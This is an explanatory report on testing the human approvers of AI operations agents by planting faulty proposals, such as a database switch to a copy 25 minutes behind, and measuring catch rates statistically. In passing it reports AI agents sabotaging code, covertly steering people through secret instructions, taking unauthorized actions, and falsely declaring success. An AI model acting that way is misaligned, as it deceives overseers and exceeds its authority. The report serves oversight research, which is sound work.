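The new display did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because they accepted two more correct answers. They rejected wrong answers faster, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers.

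The display's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

A company that redesigned its approval screen could easily make the same mistake. Engineers might work faster and say they preferred the new screen, but still miss as many bad proposals as before. Planting comparable faults before and after the change would show whether the catch rate had improved.

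### Which catch rates can be compared

In the experiments with the two agents, people had a few minutes to examine a finished, plausible piece of work, and they recognised the problem about half the time (45% for silent defects in code and 54% for wrong answers from the web). The EduPanel experts, who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, caught 44% of planted errors. These tasks differ in difficulty, so the figures don't show that one group was more careful than another.

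Anthropic's figure of 13.6% for a dangerous command is not directly comparable to the others, because its testers saw the command as one permission prompt among many while using a coding agent. The people in the other three studies had been asked to evaluate the AI's work. An approver's job is formally to evaluate, but a long run of routine restarts may make it feel more like clicking through prompts.

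The peer-review averages of two errors caught out of eight, or about three out of nine, can't be compared with any of these, because a reviewer could miss most of the errors and still correctly reject the paper.

### How on-call engineers differ from people in a laboratory

Participants in the coding study would not have to deal with the consequences of the code they accepted. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check a serious one more. An on-call engineer who approves the wrong restart may be woken again an hour later, which is a reason to read the proposal carefully. But the engineer is also responsible for ending the outage, which can lead them to approve quickly.

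Engineers also know their own systems. Someone who has looked after prod-api for two years may remember that its memory always climbs during the nightly backup, which a stranger could not learn from the proposal. The coding study offers some evidence that expertise helps. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

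Long exposure to a reliable agent probably has the opposite effect. In the coding study, two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and in the final web study half of the answers were wrong. If the agents had nearly always been right, the same participants would probably have caught a smaller share of their errors because of the low-prevalence effect. In interviews before the coding study, one regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

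Neither study followed anyone through months of sound proposals. An engineer who knows prod-api might easily spot a bad restart from the memory graph, but after six months of correct restarts, the engineer may no longer open the graph.

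## How could planted proposals be run in an approval queue for AI operations?

An organisation could plant a faulty restart proposal in the queue to find out whether that engineer still opens the graph. Several publications recommend something like this, but a search in late 2026 found no published catch rates from a live operations queue. A team trying it has to work out most of the details itself, drawing on practices from airports and crime laboratories and on experiments with coding agents.

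### How far practice has got

The recommendations come with little evidence of their own. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting canaries in agents' output and cite two airport studies, one by Hofer and Schwaninger and the other by Buser and colleagues. The engineering blog tianpan.co suggests "occasional injected test cases that should be rejected" but reports no results. TinyFish's company article, *designing review that resists its own collapse*, also reports none. It recommends testing continuously and tracking each reviewer separately, because a team's average can hide one person's decline.

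*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a related practice called "mystery shopping" as an option for organisations that use AI to make decisions. In this practice, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This seems to test whether reviewers stand by a correct objection, whereas a planted proposal tests whether they object at all.

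Apollo Research, whose staff wrote *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, has tested the AI monitors that check Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents by planting failures in real records of the agents' work. It knows of no comparable published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. It proposes giving staff deliberately flawed proposals for decisions that a company reserves for humans, such as starting a large training run, and counting how often they override them. This is close to planting proposals in an approval queue.

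Besides the results from Anthropic's planted command, the closest evidence comes from an experiment and a game. In the experiment, summarized in RDEL's newsletter piece *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 11 developers noticed the agent's sabotage and 94 missed it. In the browser game behind scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 timed decisions on an agent's commands. They approved 12% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that exceeded the agent's task, such as reading a file of passwords. About a third of the game's commands were dangerous. People would probably miss more in a real queue, where dangerous commands are rarer, because of the low-prevalence effect.

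One field study in live operations, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), had an agent work on every incident that a team of eight on-call engineers handled over eight weeks. The engineers reviewed the agent's changes to the team's runbooks, which are written instructions for responding to incidents. The paper's description of the procedure doesn't mention planted faults.

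The resources that testing takes may be one reason for the lack of results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources.

### A database switch that would lose 25 minutes of data

Suppose the main database behind an online shop becomes slow at 2:15 one afternoon. The company keeps a standby copy, which continually receives the main database's changes so it can take over in an emergency. The agent recommends switching to the copy and attaches a graph showing that the copy is 25 minutes behind the main database.

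If the engineer approves, the shop will run on a database that is missing every order, payment and change of address since 1:50. Engineers may be able to recover some of these from the old database later, but by then the shop will have taken new orders, and merging the two sets of records is slow and error-prone. The engineer should reject the switch, or at least wait until the copy has caught up.

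Rejecting the switch is clearly right only if the main database still works. If a fire has destroyed it, approving the switch may be the least bad option, even though it loses 25 minutes of data. The planted proposal therefore has to show a database that is slow but still taking orders. A written company rule, such as never switching to a copy that is more than a minute behind, would make rejection even more clearly right.

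### Other faults worth planting

The same database could supply several other kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the approver would see |
|---|---|
| Wrong target | The graphs show the shop's database slowing down, but the agent proposes switching the payroll database. |
| Stale evidence | The graph shows the copy fully up to date, but its last reading is from yesterday evening. |
| A diagnosis the data contradict | The agent wants to take the database offline to replace a failing disk. Its own graph shows a healthy disk, and a list of running queries shows one huge report blocking the rest. |
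| Excessive scope | The agent proposes switching all 12 of the company's databases to fix one. |
| No way back | The agent proposes erasing the old database immediately after the switch. |

A planted proposal with a wrong diagnosis is a good test only if the proposed action is wrong too. If the agent blamed the disk but proposed switching to an up-to-date copy, the switch would interrupt the report and might well speed up the shop. Some engineers would approve it for that reason.

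Tests of operations agents are a good source of realistic faults to plant. *Incident-Arena* (2026) ran AI models on 20 realistic operations tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. Agents commonly failed because their repairs didn't last, they declared success too early, or they took unauthorized actions. In *SREGym* (2026), agents working on live test systems with realistic failures correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of problems. Every combination of agent and model did worse when the system also produced misleading noise. Agents in daily use are probably more reliable, because test builders choose difficult problems, but they may still fail in similar ways.

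Some of these failures wouldn't work as planted proposals. Engineers often knowingly accept a temporary repair during an outage, so approving one wouldn't necessarily mean they had missed the fault. A false claim of success comes after the approval, so a team would have to plant it in the message asking the engineer to close the incident.

Faults of the same type can also vary greatly in how hard they are to catch. *EverydayBench* (2026) planted errors in AI agents' work to see whether AI judges would notice them. The simplest judge caught 97.4% of citations to an unrelated website, but 77.8% of those that led to the wrong page of the right website. People probably find near misses harder to catch too. A proposal to switch the payroll database would be much easier to catch than one to switch a second shop database with almost the same name.

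*EverydayBench* also gave its most elaborate judge 120 unaltered items, and the judge wrongly objected to 11.7% of them. Teams should similarly include sound proposals when they try out their planted faulty proposals on experts, or they won't know whether the experts are suspicious of everything.

### What makes a planted proposal valid

Approvers must be able to detect the planted fault from the information they normally see. The 25-minute lag meets this requirement because the graph showing it is attached to the proposal. If the lag appeared only in a tool that approvers can't open, their approval of the switch wouldn't indicate whether they were paying attention.

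A planted fault can be hard to notice and still be a fair test if the evidence is on the screen. In the scalex.dev game, the command that players missed most often ran a script with a harmless name. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

But a fault can be visible on the screen and still be nearly impossible to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors when an agent's steps appeared in a long, wordy list. The team should therefore test each seed on the approvers' own screen before using it. An expert who sees the lag graph enlarged in a slide deck will spot the problem much more easily than an engineer who must scroll past 40 lines of the agent's reasoning.

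Independent experts must also agree that the proposal deserves rejection, and they should judge it without knowing it was planted. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of when people should step in to correct an AI agent, used a similar blind check. Its second annotator judged 60 records of an agent's work from files with meaningless ID codes and no answers. The annotator's verdicts closely matched those of an automated overseer, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

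In another set of 60, the same annotator pressed the wrong key three times. Correcting these slips raised agreement from 0.79 to 0.92. Asking each expert for a one-sentence reason with the verdict would make such slips easy to spot.

If an expert approves the seed, the team should point out the fault and ask again. If the expert would still approve it, the right answer is open to dispute, and the team should discard the seed. If the expert admits missing the fault and would now reject it, the seed is difficult, and the team can keep it. Keeping only the seeds that every expert spotted at once would make the library too easy.

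One disputed item in the scalex.dev game was a command that displayed the settings file for a developer's command line, which 45.9% of players approved. Some developers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so the right answer depended on a fact the players didn't have. The same problem affects proposals that are supposed to be sound. Players blocked a command to clear old build files 45% of the time, although developers run it routinely.

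The panel should include someone who runs the system. That person may know that the lag graph for this database has been broken since March and always shows 25 minutes. If so, an engineer could have a good reason to approve the switch.

### Three ways to present the database switch

The most realistic option is to alter the agent's proposal for a real incident. The shop's database really is slow, and the live dashboards show it. Software holds back the agent's sound proposal, such as stopping the report that is blocking everything else, and shows the approver the faulty switch instead. The drawback is delay, because if the engineer spends six minutes on the fake, customers wait six minutes longer for the fix.

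The software should change only the recommended action and leave the evidence alone. If it also faked the lag graph, a careful engineer might check the live dashboard, see that the copy is really one second behind, and approve the switch because it is safe. The test would then record a miss even though the engineer had checked properly.

A team can use the 25-minute example in a live queue only when a copy really is 25 minutes behind. Proposals with the wrong target or excessive scope are easier to plant because they need no false evidence.

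The delay matters much less if nothing is broken. An agent might propose switching to the copy so that it can install a routine update on the main database. If the copy is behind, perhaps because of a large overnight import, approving the switch would lose just as much data. But nobody is waiting for the update, so a ten-minute test would do little harm.

A second option is to invent the whole incident. This doesn't delay a real fix, though it still interrupts the engineer. As with a made-up problem on prod-api, anyone who checks the live dashboards will see that it is fake. A team could avoid this by slowing down a real spare database and letting its copy fall behind, but engineers might then wonder why the agent is treating a database that no customer uses as urgent.

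The third option is to replay a past incident in a separate environment, with its original graphs and a working copy of the database. *SREGym* suggests that building such environments is feasible, at least for testing AI agents. A replay can safely reproduce a major outage, and it gives every engineer the same problem. Engineers can even approve the switch and see the orders disappear. But they know it is an exercise, so their performance is weak evidence of whether they would look at the graph during normal work. Some may also remember the original incident.

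Altering proposals for work that isn't urgent is the best way to measure everyday attention. Replays are better for training new approvers and for major outages, which nobody should prolong for a test. Invented incidents are mainly useful to a team whose agent makes too few real proposals to alter.

### Building the library

People who write seeds should not approve proposals in the same queue. For each seed, the library should record the original proposal, the one change made to it, the evidence that reveals the fault, the experts' verdicts and the responses that count as catching the fault.

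The agent can write the supporting argument itself. If asked to make the best case for switching to the copy, it will write in its usual style, without the artefacts that gave away some airport images. This also makes the test suitably hard, since an agent's real mistakes tend to come with a convincing explanation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it suggests that an agent's good argument is hard to resist.

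Altering real proposals makes expert review harder, because nobody can write the finished seed in advance. The library can hold only an instruction, such as "replace the target with the database whose name is most similar". For a routine update, an expert has time to check the altered proposal before the approver sees it, but during an outage there is no time, which is another reason to plant seeds only in work that isn't urgent.

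### Choosing when to plant one

Software should choose at random when to plant a seed. Each time the agent makes a suitable proposal, the software could have a fixed chance, such as 1 in 200, of replacing it with a seed. If the team instead planted exactly one seed a week, an engineer who caught it on Monday could relax until the following Monday.

Random selection also means that some approvers will see very few planted proposals. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, the eight engineers took week-long turns on call. Over eight weeks, each would have had about one turn, so even planting one faulty proposal a week would have tested each engineer only about once, far too little to judge any individual.

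A team could plant more, but each planted proposal takes up some of the attention it is meant to measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off by comparing a system that asks its reviewer to check five actions a day with one that asks for 500. It argues that by the 300th approval a tired reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous action, though this comes from a model, not an experiment on people. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which each extra alert during a patient's visit was associated with 30% lower odds that the clinician would accept an alert. Altering a proposal turns one decision into two, so altering 1 in 200 proposals adds only 0.5% to the number of decisions, while altering 1 in 10 adds 10%.

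Most operations teams grade incidents by severity, and the software should use those grades to decide when to plant a proposal. It would be reasonable to plant none during a major outage, while the approver is handling another incident, or when a delay could make the damage worse. If an incident becomes more serious during a test, the software should cancel the test and show the real proposal immediately. Someone on duty other than the approver should also know about the planted proposal and be able to cancel it, much as the Houston laboratory told police officers about the mock cases it submitted in their names.

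A short time limit would protect real work but could distort the measurement. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Reading a proposal should take less time than checking code, but a limit of two or three minutes might still cut off the most careful approvers and not the careless ones.

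With these limits, the catch rate describes only calm periods. An engineer who reads every routine proposal might still approve any proposed fix during a major outage, and the team would need replays to get any idea of whether that happens.

### An execution block that works when other parts fail

If an approver accepts the planted database switch, it must not happen. Having the program that carries out approved changes block those on a list of planted proposals is dangerous, because the program will run any change it can't match to the list. If the list fails to load, or if a colleague copies the proposal into a new request without its label, the program will switch the database.

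In a safer design, the program carries out a change only if it comes with a valid digital signature, a code that only the system for genuine proposals can produce. The seeding software can't access the key that creates these signatures, so an approved seed can't run even if its label is missing, the list of seeds is empty and the rest of the seeding software has crashed.

The engineer's signature has to cover the exact action shown. While the engineer reads the fake, the agent's real proposal is waiting under the same incident number. If the system recorded the click as "incident approved", it might carry out the real proposal, which the engineer has never seen.

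The seed can also display a description of the switch with no working command behind it, and the seeding software can run under an account without permission to change anything. Both precautions take little effort. The team should then try to break the block in a test environment by deleting labels, disconnecting the list and restarting the program halfway through an approval.

Refusing by default also blocks genuine fixes if the signing system fails, so engineers need a reliable way to make changes by hand.

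The block also can't stop people from acting outside the queue. An engineer who finds the fake proposal convincing might run the switch command directly or ask the database team to do it, so the approver should learn that the proposal was fake as soon as they respond. The approval message should also never reach the agent, because the agent might then try to carry out the switch another way.

### The reveal and the return to real work

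The system should reveal the test immediately, since a real proposal is waiting. It should tell the approver that nothing has happened to the database, whether they caught the fault and where the evidence was. Two sentences and the lag graph with the 25 minutes circled would be enough for the database example.

It should also say who created the fault. In the sabotage experiment that RDEL summarises, developers' trust in the coding agent rose from 3.52 out of 5 before the session to 3.71 after it, then fell to 2.98 when they learned about the sabotage. Some of that fall was reasonable, because most of them had missed a serious problem. But an approver who blames the agent for a mistake that colleagues planted may start rejecting sound proposals.

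The agent's real proposal should then appear with up-to-date evidence, since the situation may have changed while the engineer was reading. The reveal should also correct anything untrue the engineer has seen. Otherwise, after an invented incident, the engineer might still believe that the copy is 25 minutes behind and refuse a safe switch an hour later. The team should also label or remove the fake in the incident's chat thread, because a colleague who joins late could mistake it for a real recommendation.

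The agent's records need the same treatment. Operations agents look up past incidents, so an agent that finds a planted switch to an outdated copy recorded as approved might propose a real one. Developers may also train agents on approvals, so seeds and the responses to them should stay out of the training data. In its guidance, the ICO similarly asks for documented controls that stop human review from introducing errors into an AI system's later decisions.

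### Retiring used seeds

An approver should never see the same seed twice, or one that a colleague has already described. The simplest rule is to retire each seed from a team's queue after its first reveal and reuse it with other teams or in training. Changing the lag from 25 minutes to 40 doesn't make a new seed, because anyone who remembers the original will check the lag graph first.

Seeds also go out of date when the system changes. If several approvers miss the 25-minute lag, for example, the best response is probably to add an automatic check that blocks any switch to a copy that is far behind. Real proposals with this fault would then stop reaching approvers, so the seed would test them on a mistake they no longer need to catch.

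### Scoring the responses that aren't a simple yes or no

The team should write its scoring rules before the first test, so that its existing opinion of the approver is less likely to influence how it scores awkward cases. The table gives one possible set of rules for the database switch.

| What the approver does | Score |
|---|---|
| Rejects it because the copy is behind | Caught, fault identified |
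| Rejects it without a reason, or for an unrelated reason | Caught, fault not identified |
| Asks why the agent wants to switch when the copy is 25 minutes behind | Caught, fault identified |
| Asks for information, such as how many customers are affected | No score until the approver decides |
| Edits it so that the switch waits for the copy to catch up | Caught, fault identified |
| Edits only the wording of the notice to customers, then approves it | Missed |
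| Escalates it and mentions the lag | Caught, fault identified |
| Escalates it without naming a concern | Escalated, reported separately |
| Does not respond in time | No response, reported separately |
| Approves it, but a second approver rejects it | Missed by the first approver, caught by the team |
| Says it looks like a test without naming the fault | Recognised, reported separately |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. Questions are therefore a useful sign of attention, but a reviewer can ask one and still miss the fault. For example, an engineer may ask how far behind the copy is, get the answer "25 minutes" and approve the switch anyway.

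The person running the test, or a prepared script, should also answer the approver's questions truthfully from the evidence already on the screen. If approvers were falsely told that the copy was up to date, they would have a good reason to approve the switch. The ICO mystery shopping exercise misleads reviewers deliberately, but a planted proposal that did so would no longer measure whether approvers read the evidence.

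Even with written rules, people will disagree about how to score some messages. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two researchers independently classified a sample of what participants had written and done, and agreed on 75% of it. Two people should therefore score each unclear response without knowing who the approver was.

How to score a timeout depends on what the agent does next. If the agent waits until someone answers, the timeout only causes a delay. If it goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, the timeout has the same effect as an approval, and the team should count it as a miss.

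Some approvers will press Approve by accident. This still counts as a miss, because in a real case the switch would have started at once. The approver can report the slip after learning that the proposal was planted, and the team can publish the catch rate with and without slips, as *Human Interventions as Labels* did for its mistyped verdicts. If slips are common, a confirmation step will help more than training.

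These choices can change the result considerably. Suppose a team plants 20 seeds. Approvers reject 11, giving the right reason for nine of them. They question one and correct one, naming the lag both times. They escalate two without naming a concern, let one time out, and approve four. The rejections, question and correction make 13 catches out of 20, or 65%. The catch rate would be 75% if the team counted every escalation as a catch, and 76% if it left out escalations and timeouts. Approvers identified the fault in only 11 cases, or 55%, because two of the rejections didn't give the right reason.

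Where two people must approve a change, the team needs separate catch rates for each person and for the pair to see how much the second approver adds. If each independently catches half of the planted proposals, together they will catch 75%. But each may rely on the other to check the graph, and the pair could then do little better than one person.

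## How many planted proposals are needed, and what can the catch rate tell you?

An approver who catches 8 of 10 planted proposals has a catch rate of 80%, but ten are too few to show whether the approver usually catches half of such faults or nearly all of them. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate about 95 times in 100, runs from about 49% to 94%. If the approver catches 80 of 100, the rate is still 80% but the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

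These intervals use the Wilson method, which a statistics handbook from NIST describes. If an approver catches a share p of n seeds, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The method still works when someone has a perfect score. An approver who catches 10 of 10 gets an interval from 72% to 100%, so a perfect record on ten seeds is compatible with missing one fault in four.

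The interval accounts only for luck. In the earlier scoring example, a team caught 13 of 20 seeds, which gives an interval of 43% to 82%. That range leaves out the effect of scoring rules, which moved the team's catch rate between 55% and 76%. The choice of seeds adds more uncertainty. If 20 approvers each see the same four seeds, the team has 80 catch trials but has tested only four faults, and four other faults might have given a very different rate.

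### How long it takes to collect enough seeds

An approver who handles 40 proposals a week, 2.5% of them planted, sees an average of one planted proposal a week, or 26 in half a year without holidays. If the approver catches 21 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 62% to 91%. This is enough to show that the approver usually notices such faults, but not that they are more careful than a colleague who caught 18.

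Pooling a team's results gives an answer much sooner. An organisation needs about 80 seeds before the change and 80 after it to detect a fall in a team's catch rate from 80% to 60%. This assumes 80% power, meaning the comparison would detect a fall of that size four times out of five. It also assumes a 5% two-sided test, which would show a change one time in 20 if nothing had changed. The table uses the same assumptions for other falls, for a team of eight approvers who each see one seed a week.

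| Fall in the team's catch rate | Seeds needed in each period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 40% | about 23 | 3 weeks |
| From 80% to 60% | about 80 | 10 weeks |
| From 80% to 70% | about 290 | 37 weeks |

A team of this size would quickly find out if half of its careful reviewing had stopped, but it would need to plant proposals for almost a year and a half to confirm a ten-point decline. For a single approver, confirming even the fall from 80% to 60% would take 80 weeks in each period.

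The seeds have to be equally hard to catch in both periods, which a team can arrange by drawing them at random from the same library. The team should also choose the comparison dates in advance. If it checks the figures every week and stops at the first alarming result, it will get false alarms far more often than one time in 20.

### Ranking individual approvers

An organisation that wants to rank its approvers needs reliable scores, meaning that most of the variation between people reflects real differences. Buser and colleagues analysed four years of airport data and found that, averaged over those years, each screener needed 125 projections for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. At one planted proposal a week, an approver would take nearly two and a half years to reach 125 and more than nine years to reach 481.

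The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how reliability changes with the number of trials. If a test has reliability r₁ and an organisation makes it k times as long, the new reliability is

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Buser and colleagues found that the formula closely matched their data. For the approver with 26 seeds, k is 26 ÷ 125, or 0.208, and r₁ is 0.7. The top of the fraction is 0.208 × 0.7 = 0.146, and the bottom is 1 − 0.792 × 0.7 = 0.446. This gives a predicted reliability of about 0.33, which means that chance would account for two thirds of the variation in half-year scores.

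Suppose an organisation retrains the lower-scoring half of its approvers. If scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.33, about 31% of those it retrains actually belong in the better half. That share falls to 18% at a reliability of 0.7, 15% at 0.8 and 10% at 0.9. If the organisation singles out only the lowest few, a larger proportion of its choices will be mistakes.

This is why the textbook minimum for reliability rises from 0.7 for comparing groups to 0.8, and preferably more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for a person. Errors in a group comparison partly cancel out, because some people score too high and others too low. Nothing offsets the error in one person's score, so someone could have to retrain because of an unlucky half-year.

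The airport figures may be too pessimistic for approvers, because nearly all the airport's screeners were good and so differed little. Engineers might differ far more, since some may read every graph while others read nothing. The next table shows how much the size of these differences matters, assuming an average catch rate of 80% and seeds drawn at random for each person.

| Spread of true catch rates (standard deviation) | Reliability with 26 seeds | Seeds needed for 0.8 | Seeds needed for 0.9 |
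|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.29 | 252 | 567 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.63 | 60 | 135 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.90 | 12 | 27 |

The airport's averages are close to the first row, which suggests that its screeners typically differed from the average by only four or five points. If approvers differ by 20 points, planting one faulty proposal a week for half a year could be enough to rank them.

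An organisation can't know the spread in advance, but it can estimate reliability from its own results. It would randomly split each approver's seeds into two halves, correlate the two sets of scores across approvers, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for each score being based on only half the seeds. This takes a large workforce, because a correlation based on eight engineers would be little better than a guess. Buser and colleagues had more than 400 screeners in every half-year.

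### Why the catch rate needs a false rejection rate beside it

Suppose two approvers both catch 80% of faulty proposals, but one wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals and the other 40%. If 10 in 1,000 proposals are faulty, each approver stops eight of them, but the first also rejects about 50 sound proposals and the second almost 400.

The most common way to combine the two rates is a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

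d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80%, −1.64 for 5% and −0.25 for 40%. So the first approver has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and the second has 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. Someone who rejects sound and faulty proposals equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever their catch rate.

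An organisation can estimate the false rejection rate by having experts check only the rejected proposals. They count the mistaken rejections and divide by the total number of proposals, which is close to the number of sound ones when faults are rare. An approver who rejects 1% of proposals would give the experts about ten rejections to check in half a year.

The analyst also can't calculate d′ directly for someone who has caught all ten of their seeds, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The analyst has to adjust the counts first, and with so few seeds the adjustment can noticeably change the result.

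### The dispute over d′

Researchers disagree about whether d′ suits screening data. It assumes that evidence varies equally among faulty and sound items. Hofer and Schwaninger tested this assumption in an earlier paper, *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, with 62 people who looked for bombs in X-ray images before and after training. The results didn't follow the curve that d′ predicts. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended also reporting A′, which is calculated from the same two rates but doesn't assume a bell curve, and said that either measure was better than the catch rate alone.

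Fifteen years later, Schwaninger co-wrote a study that rejected both measures for this task. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), professional screeners inspected some bags as they normally would and others after being told to be more suspicious. A valid measure of sensitivity should stay about the same in both conditions, because the instruction changes how willing people are to raise an alarm, not how well they can see.

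For prohibited items that the screeners had not met in training, the catch rate rose from 58% to 71% and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Their average d′ fell from 1.63 to 1.27, which would wrongly suggest that they had become worse at the task. A′ fell too. A third measure, called d_a, hardly changed:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(catch rate) − s × z(false rejection rate))

The slope s allows the evidence to vary more among bags with a threat than among harmless ones, as it would if some threats were obvious and others well hidden. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues set s to 0.6 for this comparison, based on earlier research, and estimated it at about 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners. The first experiment's results come from only 21 screeners because ten others didn't follow the instruction to be more suspicious.

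The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two approvers. For example, an approver who catches 60% of seeds and wrongly rejects 2% of sound proposals has a higher d′ than a colleague who catches 85% and wrongly rejects 15% (2.3 versus 2.1). But the colleague has the higher d_a when the slope is 0.5 (2.0 versus 1.6).

Sterchi and colleagues advise calculating both, and a sensible way to apply that advice is to treat a difference as real only if it appears in both. Faulty proposals probably vary in difficulty more than sound ones do, so d′ may mislead in an approval queue too, but the slope for approvers is unknown. Most operations teams will find the two underlying rates more useful than any combined score, because they can weigh the rates by how much harm a missed fault and a delayed fix would each do.

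### Estimating how many real faults slipped through

A catch rate can also help estimate how many real faults approvers missed. The method comes from software testing, where Harlan Mills proposed planting known errors in a program before testers looked for the real ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, explains that the method is adapted from one biologists use to count fish. They release a known number of marked fish into a lake, catch a sample, and estimate the total from the share of the sample that is marked.

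Suppose that over some months a team catches 16 of 20 seeds and also catches 8 real faults. If approvers catch real faults as often as seeds, those 8 are 80% of the real faults that reached them:

real faults = 8 × 20 ÷ 16 = 10

About 10 real faults existed, and the team missed 2. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives students a larger example, in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The same calculation gives a total of 300 real faults, of which 81 are still in the program.

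The estimate depends heavily on real faults being as easy to catch as seeds. If approvers catch only half of real faults, the same 8 catches mean that 16 faults existed and 8 got through, four times as many misses. The seed results can't show which figure is right. The airport screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real objects in covert tests, so the estimate for an approval queue is more likely to be too low than too high.

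The Air Force report explains that this happens because some errors are much harder to find than others. If the hardest ones are never found, the calculation estimates only the number of easier errors. Other differences raise the estimate, such as two testers using methods that lead them to different errors, but that problem arises mainly when a second tester's findings replace planted errors.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. The researchers planted single errors in 17 independently written versions of the same program, producing 408 faulty programs, and measured how long each ran before failing. Both the planted errors and the programs' own errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find, which the researchers took as support for treating the two kinds as roughly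 equal in difficulty overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, so matching planted errors to real ones by type does not guarantee that they are equally hard to find.

In a few cases the planted error also corrected a real one. This could happen in an approval queue too. If the agent wrongly proposes restarting prod-api and the seeding software replaces the target at random, the software might pick the application that does need a restart. The approver would be right to accept that seed, but the approval would be scored as a miss.

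Estimating each kind of fault separately removes some of the error. Suppose 10 of the 20 seeds had the wrong target and approvers caught all of them, while the other 10 had stale evidence and approvers caught 6. Suppose also that the 8 real faults they caught were 2 wrong targets and 6 cases of stale evidence. The estimated totals are then 2 real wrong targets and 10 real cases of stale evidence, so the team missed an estimated 4 real faults, twice the original figure.

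Small numbers add to the uncertainty even if the assumption holds. The interval for catching 16 of 20 seeds runs from 58% to 92%, so a team that caught 8 real faults could have missed fewer than one or almost six. The 8 catches also need checking, because if experts decide that two of them were sound proposals that the team wrongly rejected, the estimated total of real faults falls from 10 to 7.5.

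### Re-examining a sample of real approvals

The direct way to find missed faults is to have experts recheck proposals that approvers accepted. Laboratories that read cervical smears (Pap tests) have done this for decades. Their screeners, like approvers, see mostly normal cases, and no one would ordinarily look again at a smear a screener has passed. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, standard quality control includes re-examining 10% of the smears that screeners judged negative, and laboratories can use the results to assess individual screeners.

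The results are easy to misread because two different rates can be confused. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review from the US public health agency, found published miss rates ranging from less than 1% to 93%, partly because some researchers had reported the share of negative smears that turned out to be abnormal instead of the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory had missed. In a study by Yobs and colleagues, only 2.0% of 19,474 smears first read as negative proved abnormal on re-examination, but the laboratories had missed 30% of abnormal cases.

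An operations team could make the same mistake. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are faulty and approvers catch 5, only about 0.5% of the approvals are wrong. A manager who hears that 99.5% of approvals were correct may not realise that half of the faults got through.

The measured miss rate also depended on how the laboratories chose the smears. According to the CDC review, an accurate miss rate requires a random sample, but some researchers had looked back at the smears of women who later developed cancer or a serious precursor. Hatem and Wilbur re-examined 17 such smears and found that the laboratory had missed an abnormality in 65%. An operations team that reviewed only the approvals before major outages would similarly find many faults but learn little about its usual miss rate. The review would still give the team realistic ideas for seeds.

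A random sample of approvals can be inconclusive even when reviewers find no faults in it. Suppose an approver accepts about 1,000 proposals in half a year and rejects 8 faulty ones. Experts re-examine 200 of the approvals and find nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of the approvals could still be faulty, which would be 15 missed faults. The approver might therefore have missed anywhere from none to nearly two thirds of the faulty proposals.

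The second look can also miss more than the first. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used results from a clinical trial of an automated system to work out how often re-examination failed. At the threshold for the mildest abnormalities, people re-examining slides missed 73% of the abnormal ones, more than three times the miss rate of the original screening. Someone re-examining smears a colleague has already passed has even less reason to expect an abnormality, and the remaining slides are often the difficult ones. Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories can't use routine re-examination to calculate how much the first reader misses.

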